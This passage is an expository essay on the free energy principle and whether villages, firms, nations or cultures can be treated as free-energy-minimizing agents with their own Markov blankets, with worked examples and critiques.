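# Whether Societies and Cultures Minimize Free Energy as Single Agents

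## Surprise, free energy and statistical boundaries

The free energy principle is a mathematical claim about systems that keep themselves distinct from their surroundings. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, introduced it about twenty years ago as a theory of the brain. He and others have since extended it to cells, whole organisms and, in principle, anything that holds together for a while. According to the principle, every such system can be described as reducing variational free energy, a statistical quantity that roughly measures how badly the system's expectations fit what it encounters. Some proponents also apply the principle to groups of people. *Answering Schrödinger's question* (Ramstead, Badcock and Friston, 2018) lists "cultural ensembles" among the principle's applications.

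In a farming village on a river, one household watches the water level at the ford, another counts rainy days, and each revises its opinion about whether the year will be dry. The village also has a customary planting date that no single person chose, and ditches older than anyone who uses them. When the river drops, the planting date shifts and the ditches open. Does the village itself track the weather, with its own expectations in addition to those of its people, or is "the village tracks the weather" just shorthand for saying that the villagers do? Stating this question precisely requires a few technical terms.

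### Surprise and variational free energy

In this literature, surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an observation, −ln p(o). Many papers call it "surprisal" to distinguish it from the feeling. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* gives the example of an elephant in an office, which has a tiny probability and therefore a large surprise. An observation that was certain has a surprise of zero, and each halving of the probability adds about 0.69. Surprise always depends on the model as well as the observation, so the same elephant would have a much lower surprise under a circus manager's model.

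The model is a generative model, a joint probability distribution over observations and the hidden causes that produce them. The causes are hidden in the sense that the system observes only their effects. For the village, let the cause be the kind of year, dry or wet, and the observation be the river at the ford, low or normal. Suppose that a year is dry with probability 0.25, and that the river runs low with probability 0.8 in a dry year and 0.2 in a wet one. A low river then has probability 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35, and its surprise is −ln 0.35, about 1.05. A villager who sees the low river should use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to raise the probability of a dry year from 0.25 (the prior) to 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57 (the posterior).

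With two kinds of year, anyone can do this on paper. Realistic models defeat the method, because the probability of an observation is a sum over every possible combination of causes. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives the example of a small model with 80 unknowns that take ten values each, where the sum has 10⁸⁰ terms. Variational inference, a technique that machine learning took over from statistical physics, avoids the sum. One starts with some manageable belief q about the causes, scores it, and adjusts it until the score stops falling. The score is variational free energy:

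F = KL(q || p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

Here s stands for the hidden causes and p(s|o) for the exact posterior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so F is never smaller than surprise and equals it only when the belief q matches the exact posterior. Nobody can compute that posterior, but F also equals the average, under q, of ln q(s) − ln p(o, s), which requires only the belief and the generative model.

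Suppose three villagers share the model above, see the same low river and come away with different beliefs.

| Belief in "dry" | Divergence from the posterior | F | Complexity | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 1.26 |
| 0.57 | 0.00 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.26 | 1.31 | 0.95 | 0.36 |

A belief of 0.9 gives a free energy of about 1.31. Moving to the exact posterior lowers it to 1.05, where only the surprise remains. A villager who ignores the river and stays at 0.25 has a slightly lower free energy than one who panics and moves to 0.9. The last two columns, which add up to F, show why. Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior, and inaccuracy is how poorly the belief predicts the observation. Near-certainty of drought predicts a low river very well, but moving that far on one reading adds more complexity than it removes inaccuracy.

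Variational free energy gets its name from a formal resemblance to free energy in physics, since one can also write F as an "energy" term minus an entropy, but it is not energy of the kind stored in firewood or grain. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) say that it is not the free energy of statistical mechanics. The entropy in their formula is the spread of a belief about the outside world, which usually grows as the entropy of the system's own internal states shrinks. Ramstead and colleagues (2018) had linked the two kinds of free energy more closely, claiming that lowering average variational free energy entails lowering thermodynamic entropy. The later statement is more careful and preferable. A village can fill its granary without any change in its variational free energy. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian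 Revolution* (2020) argues that because variational free energy only measures dissimilarity between mathematical functions, any biological content in the principle has to come from somewhere else.

### Markov blankets and steady states

To speak of a system's beliefs about its surroundings, one first has to say where the system stops. The principle does this with a Markov blanket, an idea from the statistics of networks. A Markov blanket is a set of states that makes the states inside it statistically independent of the states outside, once the blanket states are known. In symbols, with b for the blanket:

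p(internal, external | b) = p(internal | b) × p(external | b)

The condition "once the blanket states are known" matters because the inside and outside are usually correlated, often strongly, through the blanket. If they were independent even without that condition, they would be two unrelated systems.

The usual illustration is a cell. Friston and colleagues divide it, together with its surroundings, into four kinds of state:

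- External states are conditions outside the cell, such as the concentration of a nutrient.
- Sensory states are those of the cell's surface. External states affect them, and they affect the interior, but the interior does not affect them.
- Internal states are the chemistry within.
- Active states are those of the filaments under the membrane that move the cell. Internal states affect them, and they affect the outside, but the outside does not affect them.

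Sensory and active states together make up the blanket. Influence runs in a loop from the outside to the surface, to the chemistry inside, to the filaments and back to the outside. A biologist who knew the exact state of the surface and the filaments would learn nothing more about the chemistry inside by measuring the nutrient outside. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) adds that a cell stops existing as a cell when its blanket breaks down, because nothing then distinguishes it from everything else.

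A blanket is a boundary among variables, as Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022) stress in *On Bayesian Mechanics*. It need not coincide with any wall or skin, though the example of the cell makes it look more physical than it is. Researchers also disagree about what a blanket is in a real system. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) notes the complaint that the literature conflates a purely statistical notion with one that also restricts the flow of influence.

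A boundary that lasted an instant would hardly mark off a thing, so the usual derivation adds a steady state, in which the probabilities of a system's states stay constant while the system keeps moving and exchanging energy. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, explain it with coffee and cream. If the cup is left alone, the cream spreads until the mixture is even, which is an equilibrium. If somebody keeps stirring in one direction, the mixture stays just as even, but the liquid circulates only as long as the stirring supplies energy. Living things resemble the stirred cup. A body burns food all day and its temperature varies, but the probability of finding it at 37 degrees stays about the same.

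Steady state is a strong assumption for anything with a history. Ramstead and colleagues point out in *On Bayesian Mechanics* that one can drop this assumption by assigning probabilities to whole paths through time instead of to states, but this version supports fewer conclusions about how the system moves.

### From keeping a boundary to inferring the surroundings

Millidge and colleagues and de Vries give roughly the following argument that a thing that persists also infers.

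1. Write the system and its surroundings as one set of variables x that change through a regular push and some random noise: dx/dt = f(x) + ω.
2. Assume a steady state with probabilities p(x). One can then split the push f into a part that climbs towards more probable states and a part that circulates without changing the probabilities, like the stirring. Noise keeps knocking the system off course, and the climbing part brings it back.
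3. Add a Markov blanket. Internal and active states now respond to the outside only through the blanket, so one can write their motion using only the probabilities of the system's own states. They tend towards configurations that are typical of that system. Typical means probable, and probable means low surprise.
4. For any given state of the blanket, there is a most likely internal state and also a probability distribution over what lies outside. Pair the two. The internal state can now stand for a distribution, say by fixing the mean and spread of a bell curve, and that distribution is the system's "belief" q. With q in place, the fall in surprise becomes a fall in variational free energy, and the system looks as if it were inferring its surroundings.

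Everything before the pairing is mathematics, given assumptions that specialists still dispute. The pairing is an interpretive step that De Vries says is "not forced by the dynamics themselves", which the equations of motion already specify in full. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), a short application of the principle to product design, also lists the pairing as a separate condition. The system must have a blanket, and we must also be able to describe it as if it had a generative model.

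Friston and colleagues ask whether the talk of inference in their own derivation is "just teleological window-dressing". Ordinary variational inference shrinks the gap between a belief and the exact posterior, but in their derivation the gap is zero from the start because they define the belief as the exact posterior. They answer that the most likely paths of the internal and active states match those of a Bayesian filter, the kind of algorithm that engineers use to track an aircraft from noisy radar. This formal result shows that the comparison with inference is more than a figure of speech, but it does not show that anything in the system represents the world the way a navigator's chart does.

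The mathematics also doesn't determine which side of the blanket is the system. If the labels are swapped, the same derivation has the outside inferring the inside, as both Friston and colleagues and Millidge and colleagues acknowledge. So if a village infers the weather in this sense, its valley also infers the village. This is harmless as long as "belief" means only a probability distribution, as it does in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, but it is a problem for anyone who wants the word to imply a mind.

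### Action and active inference

A system can also lower its free energy by changing what it observes. Suppose the villagers can open a gate on a pond above the ford to bring the river back to its normal height. A normal river has probability 0.65 in their model, so its surprise is only 0.43, compared with the earlier 1.05. But a villager who sees a normal river and still gives "dry" a probability of 0.57 has a free energy of about 1.25, which is higher than before because dry years seldom go with a normal river in this model. Free energy falls to 0.43 only if the villagers take the water they released as evidence of a wet year.

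So a model that only predicts the weather gives the villagers no sensible reason to open the gate. Active inference, the theory of perception and action built on the free energy principle, provides a reason by including preferences in the generative model. In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) call this part the preference prior. It is an expectation about the kinds of observation the agent will meet, and it usually stays fixed whatever happens. If the villagers' model gives a high probability to damp fields in June, even in a drought, then dry fields are surprising, and the villagers can remove the surprise by opening the gate.

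Evaluating a plan requires another quantity, because the observations it would lead to have not happened yet. A plan's expected free energy is higher the further its predicted results are from the preferred ones, and the more uncertainty it would leave about hidden causes. The agent favours plans with low expected free energy. Walking upstream to look at the snow can therefore be worthwhile because it reduces uncertainty, even though it waters nothing. Despite its name, expected free energy is not a bound on surprise. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) showed that it is also not simply variational free energy extended into the future. The more natural extension derived in the paper discourages exploration.

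The free energy principle and active inference are easy to confuse, partly because researchers describe their relationship differently. Kirchhoff and colleagues call active inference a corollary of the principle, while Millidge, Seth and Buckley call it a process theory, an account of how particular systems carry out what the principle describes in general. The difference matters most for evidence. Friston and colleagues compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which is no guide to throwing a ball. On their account, the free energy principle is a general description of things defined in a certain way, and no experiment could refute it because it is a mathematical statement. There is a testable theory only once someone commits to a specific generative model for a specific system.

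Waade and colleagues note that one can use active inference as a model of behaviour without accepting the free energy principle. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of how machines learn from reward, treats the principle as equivalent to standard variational inference, expressed in neuroscientists' own vocabulary.

If the village has a Markov blanket and keeps its character over time, the free energy principle offers a description of it as minimizing free energy, and almost any harvest record would be consistent with that description. A testable claim that the village performs active inference is much stronger, because someone must specify what the village observes, which hidden causes its model contains and what it prefers. Planting dates from the last fifty years could then show that this specification is wrong.

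## The argument that communities and cultures minimize free energy

The case for treating a village or a culture as a free-energy minimizer comes mostly from papers that Maxwell Ramstead, then a doctoral student in philosophy at McGill University, wrote with Friston and others between 2016 and 2019. Ramstead's thesis, *Have we lost our minds?* (2019), collects four of these papers and describes their scope as "from cells to societies, and everything in between". No single paper sets out the whole argument for societies, so readers have to piece it together. Its main parts are a picture of living things as nested boundaries, an account of how people absorb a culture, and a view about where a mind ends. *Variational ecology and the physics of sentient systems* (Ramstead, Constant and colleagues, 2019) adds an account of how organisms and the surroundings they build come to fit each other.

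### Blankets within blankets

In *Answering Schrödinger's question*, Ramstead and colleagues propose "variational neuroethology", which explains living things at every scale as nested Markov blankets that minimize free energy. Each cell has a blanket, so cells can affect one another only through their surfaces. These contacts are sparse, which can produce a blanket around a whole group of cells. The cells that line an organ, for instance, screen the cells inside it from the rest of the body, much as a membrane screens the inside of a cell. The paper argues that organs form a body in the same way, and it extends the argument up to the species.

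To move up a level, one takes the blanket states of the smaller things, ignores their internal states, and combines the blanket states into a few slowly changing mixtures. These mixtures are the states of the next level, where one looks for blankets again. This is a kind of coarse-graining, which means replacing many small-scale variables with a few large-scale ones. Because only slow mixtures are kept, larger things change more slowly, and what was purposeful at one level becomes random noise at the next. For example, a household in our village that plants a week late because its ox is sick has a good reason, but in a record of the village's average planting date over a century, its decision is a small random fluctuation.

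Ramstead and colleagues hold that the same surprise-reducing behaviour must occur at every level, because each level depends on the others for its existence, but that the mechanism can differ. They suggest that a brain reduces surprise by passing predictions and errors between its layers, and that evolution does so by selecting among variants, which they treat as a form of Bayesian model selection. A society would therefore not need an equivalent of neurons, only some process of its own that reduces surprise.

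A principle that covers everything alive can't explain why one species differs from another. The authors concede that it imposes only "relatively modest constraints", and they supplement it with four questions that the ethologist Niko Tinbergen asked in 1963 about any behaviour: what it is good for, how it arose in the history of the species, how it develops in the individual, and what mechanism produces it at the time. We can ask similar questions about the village's planting date. Perhaps the date protects the crop from drought, comes from the calendar of an older settlement, passes to children who help with the planting, and takes effect each year when the river drops. These answers contain nearly everything specific we would know about the custom. Variational neuroethology adds the claim that all four processes reduce the same quantity.

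The paper discusses culture only briefly. Its main claim about culture is that "cultural ensembles minimise free energy by enculturing their members", so that the members share priors about what deserves attention. The authors also assert that humans minimize more free energy than any other species, but they give no measurement. They say that how to bring culture into their theory of the human mind is "an open question", and they refer to an earlier paper for the mechanism.

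### How members come to share priors

Ramstead, Veissière and Kirmayer (2016) begin *Cultural Affordances* by asking how children learn their society's expectations if nobody teaches them. By the age of five, most children have picked up the dominant expectations, including biases about ethnic groups that their parents never taught them and may not consciously hold. Children from minority groups often prefer the dominant group to their own.

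The argument relies on affordances, a psychological term for the actions that surroundings make possible for a creature with the right abilities. An unpaved road affords walking to anyone who can walk. A red traffic light affords stopping only to people who know the convention and expect others to know it too. The first kind of affordance is called natural and the second conventional. Conventional affordances depend on guesses about other people's guesses, since on this account people behave "according to the way they expect others to expect them to behave". On an empty street at four in the morning, the same light may afford driving through, because the driver infers that nobody is there to judge.

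Attention connects this to free energy. In many models of the brain based on the free energy principle, a prediction error has more influence when the brain expects it to be reliable. Precision, the inverse of the variance, measures this reliability, and "attention" in these models means weighting errors by their precision.

Suppose a villager expects the rains in 40 days, with a standard deviation of 10 days. Then the swallows return early, which suggests 20 days. If she gives this second estimate a standard deviation of 5 days, it has four times the precision of her earlier expectation, and her new estimate is 24 days. If she gives it a standard deviation of 20 days, it has a quarter of the precision, and her new estimate is 36 days. Two villages that see the swallows return at the same time could therefore plant 12 days apart because their people have learned to trust that sign to different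 degrees.

Ramstead, Veissière and Kirmayer propose that people learn what to trust through "regimes of shared attention", practices that direct everyone's attention in regular ways. When adults stop work to watch the swallows, the child watches too. Her brain learns the regularities in what she attends to, and these become her priors, including those about which signals are reliable. When she grows up, she looks where the adults looked, and her children follow her gaze. A regime can also teach people what to ignore. Strangers in a city, for example, avert their eyes and leave each other alone, which the sociologist Erving Goffman called "civil inattention". Buildings, tools and signs also direct attention, so some of what a community knows lies outside anybody's head, as with the village's old ditches.

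Shared priors also make people easier to predict. If every household trusts the swallows, each can predict when its neighbours will want water in the ditch. The authors describe social norms as "entropy-minimizing devices" because norms reduce people's uncertainty about one another.

This is a plausible account of enculturation, but it is a hypothesis, and the paper reports no experiment on it. One test would be whether children who grow up with different practices of attention give different weight to the same cue. More importantly for societies, the paper attributes the minimizing of free energy to organisms and to the evolution that selects among them. It treats even built environments as an extra level of a model that human beings use. *Answering Schrödinger's question* cites this work for the claim that cultural ensembles minimize free energy, which shifts the minimizing from the people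 to the ensemble. The 2016 mechanism explains how members could come to share priors, but it doesn't show that the group has a free energy of its own that falls when they come to share them.

### Boundaries that depend on the question

*Multiscale integration* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2019) addresses a dispute about where the mind ends. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy had used Markov blankets to argue that it ends at the edge of the nervous system, roughly at the sense organs and the spinal cord. Other philosophers count the body, or even tools and surroundings, as parts of the mind. The paper instead argues that cognition has multiple, nested boundaries, and that the relevant one depends on the phenomenon and on what the investigator wants to explain. For example, when a person's temperature departs from its usual value, cells in the skin react, hairs rise, and the body may shiver.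 People in the desert may also regulate their temperature by wearing robes, as Bedouins do. A physiologist studying temperature regulation can reasonably stop at the skin, while an anthropologist would want to include the robe and the custom of wearing it.

The authors call their claims "ontological" and say that living systems create their own boundaries by the way they behave. On their view, a great many blankets really exist, and our interests only select among them. This makes it easier to grant that a society has a boundary, but harder to conclude anything special from that, since so many other things have one too.

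The paper then joins the levels by claiming that "there is only one (hierarchical) generative model" for the whole nest of blankets, although each part also has its own, and that the free energy of the whole is the sum of the free energies at each scale. The authors illustrate this with a 2015 simulation in which eight identical cells arrange themselves into a target shape. Every cell has the same model, which predicts the signals it would receive and send at each position in the shape. At the start, no cell has information about its own position, and it can't infer its position from its neighbours because they have no information about theirs either. As each cell moves and signals to lower its own free energy, they all find their places, and the group's total free energy falls as well.

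In *A Multi-scale View of the Emergent Complexity of Life*, Hesp, Ramstead and colleagues suggest modelling culture in the same way, by "equipping all cultural agents with the same cultural priors". The simulation is a good analogy for the benefits of shared priors, but a weaker one for a model that belongs to the group, because the programmers gave every cell a plan of the finished shape. The villagers' planting date is interesting because nobody needed a plan of the whole.

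*Multiscale integration* is also cautious. It says the challenge is still "to develop the theoretical apparatus" for describing boundaries at higher scales, and one of its examples of a higher-scale system is an insect together with the leaf it eats. It describes the generative model as "a mathematical construct", a tool for explaining how a system's beliefs change, and suggests only "more speculatively" that the system itself follows the model as a guide. If the model is mainly the scientist's tool, it isn't clear what it would mean for a society to have a generative model.

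### The argument in five premises

Put together, these papers suggest the following argument:

1. A society has a Markov blanket.
2. It keeps to a limited set of characteristic states.
3. Anything that does both can be described as minimizing variational free energy under a generative model.
4. That model belongs to the society, not only to its members.
5. Having such a model makes the society an agent.

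Proponents usually derive premise 1 from the general idea that anything we can distinguish from its surroundings must have a Markov blanket. Hesp and colleagues therefore apply the scheme to "single cells, organisms, social and cultural groups". Kim, Esteves and colleagues (2022), in *An Active Inference Account of Touch and Verbal Communication in Therapy*, write that "a nation is also defined by a Markov blanket", on the grounds that all countries maintain a boundary between inside and outside. They make the remark in passing, in a paper about treating chronic pain and emotional disorders, and don't say which variables form the nation's blanket. A guarded border does not by itself establish the conditional independence that a Markov blanket requires. Critics of premise 1 point out that people belong to several groups at once and that outside influences can reach almost any member directly.

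For premise 2, Hesp and colleagues hold that living things stay intact only by keeping their states from scattering, and they apply this to societies too. Societies that last do have recognizable habits, but a society can change its language, religion and form of government over a few centuries and historians will still treat it as the same society. Critics therefore ask which states are the characteristic ones and what the society is preserving. *Answering Schrödinger's question* includes "cultural patterns" among an organism's characteristic states, which is different from saying that a culture has characteristic states of its own.

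The mathematics of the free energy principle supports premise 3. *A Variational Synthesis of Evolutionary and Developmental Dynamics* contains a version of the premise as a lemma about organisms and other "particles": if their dynamics have a certain form, they "can be expressed as minimising a variational free energy functional". The redescription charge is the objection that describing things this way only restates known facts in new vocabulary. Someone who makes this charge can accept premise 3 entirely and still question how much it explains. If everything that persists fits the description, knowing that this village fits it tells us little about why the village plants in April.

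Premise 4 requires a group-level model, meaning a generative model that we attribute to the collective as a whole. An opponent can reply that the members' own models, with the priors they share, already account for everything the village does, and that adding up the members' free energies doesn't give the village a belief, just as adding up their weights doesn't give it a body. Simulations are especially useful for this premise because the programmer knows what each simulated member believes and can check whether the group's behaviour fits a model that no member has.

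These papers contain very little argument for premise 5. *Multiscale integration* uses "cognition" for whatever a living system does to avoid surprise by minimizing free energy. If agency requires no more than that, premise 5 is true almost by definition. But the valley would then be an agent too, because the mathematics lets us swap the inside and the outside. Critics who think agency requires more, such as having goals and representations of one's own and acting on them, reject premise 5 even if they accept the other four.

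### Three claims about groups

One can stop at several points along this argument, and each gives a different claim. The texts tend not to distinguish these claims, so it helps to name them.

- **The member thesis:** people minimize free energy, in ways that their culture shapes.
- **The description thesis:** we can describe the group itself as minimizing free energy.
- **The agent thesis:** the group is an agent with its own model.

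The member thesis needs only active inference as an account of individual people, and none of the five premises. The description thesis needs premises 1 to 3, and the agent thesis needs all five. Someone could consistently accept the member thesis and reject the other two, which is a sensible starting point because the member thesis has much more support in these papers.

*Cultural Affordances* defends the member thesis. When it discusses the principle, it typically writes about an organism, as in "By minimizing free-energy, the organism resists entropic dissipation". *Answering Schrödinger's question* asserts the description thesis in its remark about cultural ensembles. For scientific disciplines, it goes as far as premise 4, proposing to use citations and texts to study "the sociocultural generative models instantiated by different disciplines". Disciplines are well suited to such a study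 because their members write their models down, but the paper does not carry it out.

Hesp and colleagues shift between the member thesis and the description thesis. They describe social norms as solutions that people reach through "the collective free-energy minimization of people within a particular culture". "Collective" could mean a total across individuals, as in the collective weight of a bus's passengers, or something the group itself does, as in a committee's collective decision. To explain how shared expectations arise, they use a simulation in which two artificial songbirds take turns singing and gradually come to expect the same things. Each bird predicts only its own sensory states, so the result supports the member thesis.

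*Multiscale integration* comes closest to the agent thesis because it has a single model for the whole nest and refers to "beliefs of organisms and groups of organisms" that guide action. But a belief here is a probability distribution, and the paper doesn't argue that a society has goals. Kim and colleagues' sentence about nations asserts only premise 1.

Friston discusses societies at length in *Karl Friston — Functioning Brains and Psychotic Societies*, an interview given after the 2024 US election. He calls them an "under-explored, or at least only provisionally explored, application" of the principle. Still, he expects it to work, because a description that suits a neuron should also suit a network of neurons or the World Wide Web. He says a nation's blanket lies "in the culture and in who's talking to whom", not in a fixed place on a map. Journalists and intelligence services might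 belong to it, as a receptionist might belong to an office's blanket. He also expects larger blankets to last longer. For example, the borders between warring domains in feudal Japan would have shifted faster than the border of Japan itself.

Most of this amounts to the description thesis. Friston says that anything with a lasting blanket "will look as if" it is acting on the world and making sense of it to minimize surprise. The phrase "cognitive entities" comes from the interviewer's introduction.

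Friston makes a stronger claim elsewhere in the interview. He explains that to move an arm, the brain has to turn down the signals that the arm is still, a process called sensory attenuation. He then says that in the Gaza war each side has to ignore evidence that the other is human, that the Israeli government limits the news its citizens receive, and that "exactly the same phenomena are playing out at a societal level". But a fighter who ignores such evidence is an individual with a brain, so the member thesis already covers his case. To show that censorship is sensory attenuation by a society, Friston would have to specify the society's model and show that censorship lowers the precision of some signal in it, which he doesn't do in the interview.

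He makes a more testable claim about social media. Blankets require sparse connections, so if everyone talks to everyone, the boundaries between groups dissolve and society becomes a "soup". He says numerical studies suggest that the only sustainable outcome is then a split into two camps of about equal size, citing the Brexit referendum, recent US presidential elections and Scottish independence. These examples are weak evidence because each offered voters two main options, and two sides competing for the same undecided voters often finish close together with or without social media. Scotland's 2014 referendum was also less close than he suggests, at 55 percent to 45.

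## Whether a society has a Markov blanket

The argument's first premise, that a society has a Markov blanket, was criticized early. *Answering Schrödinger's question* drew several published commentaries in 2018, including *Beyond blanket terms*, by the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and Casper Hesp, and one by Laurence Kirmayer, who had co-written *Cultural Affordances*. According to Ramstead and colleagues, who summarized the criticism a year later in *Variational ecology*, all three questioned whether the blanket is an adequate tool for anything larger than a single organism, because social phenomena "may be too transient or not sufficiently robust". For example, a market-day crowd that gathers at dawn and goes home by evening hardly lasts long enough to have a steady state, let alone a boundary within one.

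Ramstead and colleagues conceded that variational neuroethology had "yet to offer a way to individuate systems" larger than an organism acting in its environment. To individuate a system is to say where it stops and the next one starts. They explained that this is harder for societies than for cells because the usual case for blankets in living things relies on short-range forces. A molecule in the middle of a cell can't touch a nutrient outside, so any influence between them must pass through the surface. At larger scales, they wrote, it becomes "increasingly unclear how the Markov boundaries are implemented". For example, a letter from another continent can reach any villager without passing through the people who live at the edge of the village.

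### Reading a boundary off a table of influences

They replied that a blanket is statistical rather than spatial. The soldiers of a battalion belong to one system even when they are miles apart. They said that finding the blankets requires only an adjacency matrix, a table of which variables directly influence which others. In an institution, a receptionist who takes outside calls could be a sensory state, and a public relations officer who issues press releases could be an active state. Employees who deal only with other employees would be internal states.

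The method starts from a densely connected set of variables, which the investigator treats as internal. The blanket consists of the set's parents (the variables that directly influence it), its children (the variables it directly influences) and its co-parents (the other variables that directly influence those children). The remaining variables are external, and the investigator can repeat the search among them until every variable is classified. Ramstead and colleagues suggest that the same procedure would work on links in social media networks.

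Suppose a small firm has three clerks (A, B and C), a receptionist (R) and a press officer (P), and serves customers (K). In this table, a 1 means that the person in the row directly influences the person in the column.

| | A | B | C | R | P | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
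| K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |

If the three clerks are the internal states, R and P form their Markov blanket, because R is their only outside parent, P is their only outside child, and P has no other parents. The customers are then external. R is a sensory state because the customers influence it and the clerks don't. P is an active state because the clerks influence it and the customers don't.

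If B and C now talk with customers by phone, they interact directly with the outside, so neither can be internal any more and only A is left. If A then starts reading the customers' news, nobody is internal, and R and P have nobody left to screen from the outside. The firm still has the same staff, products and payroll, and most people would say it is as much a firm as before.

The phones cause another difficulty. B now hears from both A and the customers, so B is neither a sensory state nor an active one. The customers have also become co-parents with A, because both influence B, and the rule therefore puts them in A's blanket. The rule includes co-parents because knowing B's mood makes A and the customers informative about each other, even if they were independent before. If B is in a bad temper, either A or a customer may have caused it, so learning that A was pleasant all morning makes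 a rude customer more likely.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same problem with the knee-jerk reflex. The motor neurons in the spine can fire because the patient's brain sends a command or because a doctor taps the tendon with a hammer. The hammer and the command are co-parents of the firing, so the rule makes the hammer part of the patient's blanket. Leaving out co-parents avoids this result, but the remaining states then no longer guarantee conditional independence.

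A defender could use finer variables, counting what B hears as a sensory state, what B says as an active state, and what B thinks as an internal state. If we treat every employee this way, the firm has a blanket made up of its members' senses and actions. But any set of people has a blanket of this sort. If each person's senses and actions screen off that person's interior, then the senses and actions of everyone born on a Tuesday screen off all of their interiors, and people born on a Tuesday are not a society. Premise 1 is informative about societies only if the blanket is more selective than the sum of the members' own blankets, as the reception desk and press office were.

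### Firms, nations, diasporas and languages

Among real groups, firms probably come closest to the textbook case of a Markov blanket, because many deliberately route outside contact through particular departments. But their employees also go home, read newspapers and buy from competitors, so a firm's blanket is more plausible around its business variables than around whole people. For instance, the stock in its warehouse responds to customers only through orders and shipments.

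Nations are a harder case. Suppose each resident of a country has 150 regular contacts, and 2 percent of all contacts are with people abroad. If the foreign contacts fall at random, the chance that a resident has none is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 percent, so about 95 percent of residents have a direct tie to the outside. If we count only closer contacts and the foreign share drops to 0.1 percent, 86 percent of residents have no such tie. Real foreign contacts cluster in ports, border towns and migrant families, which leaves more people without any. Still, the size of the nation's interior depends heavily on how much contact the investigator counts as an influence.

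A nation that trades could still have a Markov blanket, at least where the trade passes through a few importers. A villager who buys foreign salt responds to events abroad through the price in the shop, so importers could serve as sensory states and exporters as active ones. Migration is harder to accommodate because the partition permanently assigns each variable to the inside, the outside or the blanket, whereas migrants change sides and often keep close relatives on both.

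The reply that blankets are statistical is most helpful for a diaspora, since the distance between its members no longer counts against its having a blanket. But members usually work, shop and go to school among non-members, so hardly anyone would be internal if all influences were counted. The result could be different for a single matter, such as setting the dates of festivals, where members might respond only to one another and to a few religious authorities. There could then be a blanket around the festival calendar even if there were none around the people.

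Foreign words often enter a language community through bilingual speakers. Where most people know only one language, the bilinguals could form a blanket around everyone else's vocabulary. But nearly all adult Welsh speakers also speak English, so in Wales this blanket would have almost nobody inside it. Welsh is still easy to tell apart from English, which is a problem for the general idea behind premise 1, that whatever we can distinguish from its surroundings must have a blanket. A proponent could look for other variables that do have a blanket, but would need to name them.

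All these groups also replace their members. Turnover alone can't disqualify them, because cells replace their parts too, and some slime moulds renew their entire outer membrane in roughly four to ten minutes. The natural solution is to let the variables stand for roles, so that the table stays the same when the receptionist retires and somebody else takes over the phone. However, someone has to judge that the newcomer fills the same role, and in a firm that judgement relies on job descriptions and an organization chart. The investigator has therefore identified the firm before drawing up the table. A language community has no such roles, so its variables would have to be coarse-grained, such as the share of speakers who use a given word.

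### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

In each of these cases, the boundary depended on which variables someone chose and what they counted as an influence. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this is true of Markov blankets in general, and that much of the free energy literature overlooks it. They distinguish two uses of the term.

A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced Markov blankets in 1988, is the set of variables in a model that matter for a particular inference. One example is a house with a motion alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. Someone who wants to infer whether anything moved needs to know about the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power supply. Once they know these, a call from a neighbour who heard the alarm gives them no more information about the movement.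 These four variables make up the blanket, but they are not a physical boundary around the movement.

A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its environment. Bruineberg and colleagues compare the two uses of "Markov blanket" to features of a map. We expect to find the mountains on the ground, but not the contour lines, which help us read the map.

They trace the change of use to Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup", in which floating particles affect one another through short-range forces. Friston recorded which particles had an electrochemical influence on which others, treated the eight most densely connected as internal, and found their parents, children and co-parents. These surrounded the internal particles much like a membrane around a cell.

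Bruineberg and colleagues reply that this arrangement is unsurprising when particles can affect only their near neighbours. They also question the choices that led to it. The number eight was largely arbitrary, the table left out the Newtonian forces also at work in the simulation, and a different threshold for counting a connection would have given a different table. Anyone studying a society has to make the same choices, without short-range forces to push the results towards a recognizable boundary.

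The critics conclude that Pearl blankets are uncontroversial but can't settle where an organism or a society really ends. Friston blankets could settle it, but only with further premises about how the mathematics corresponds to the world, and the answer would then depend mostly on those premises. This directly challenges *Multiscale integration*, which described its method as "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries". In the critics' view, the modeller has partly set those boundaries in advance.

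Some proponents have responded by treating blankets as modelling tools, without claiming that they really exist. This position is defensible, but it changes premise 1 into the claim that we can usefully model a society as having a blanket. That is enough for the description thesis but not for the agent thesis, since it would be odd if a society became an agent because of a modeller's choice.

Others hold that a blanket marks a real boundary if the system inside it also minimizes free energy. Bruineberg and colleagues object that researchers have described the Earth's climate as minimizing free energy, and even the Watt governor, a simple device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. The test also assumes that we can identify free-energy minimizers before we know their blankets, although the theory uses blankets to define them.

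Hesp, who had helped to write the 2018 commentary, accepts part of the critique in *Spatiotemporal constraints of causality* (2022), and argues that blankets arise from physical constraints, where interactions are local and subsystems run on different timescales. By this standard, a society such as a remote village with one road out and customs that change over generations might qualify, while a diaspora that keeps in touch by telephone probably wouldn't.

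### Why few direct influences don't guarantee a blanket

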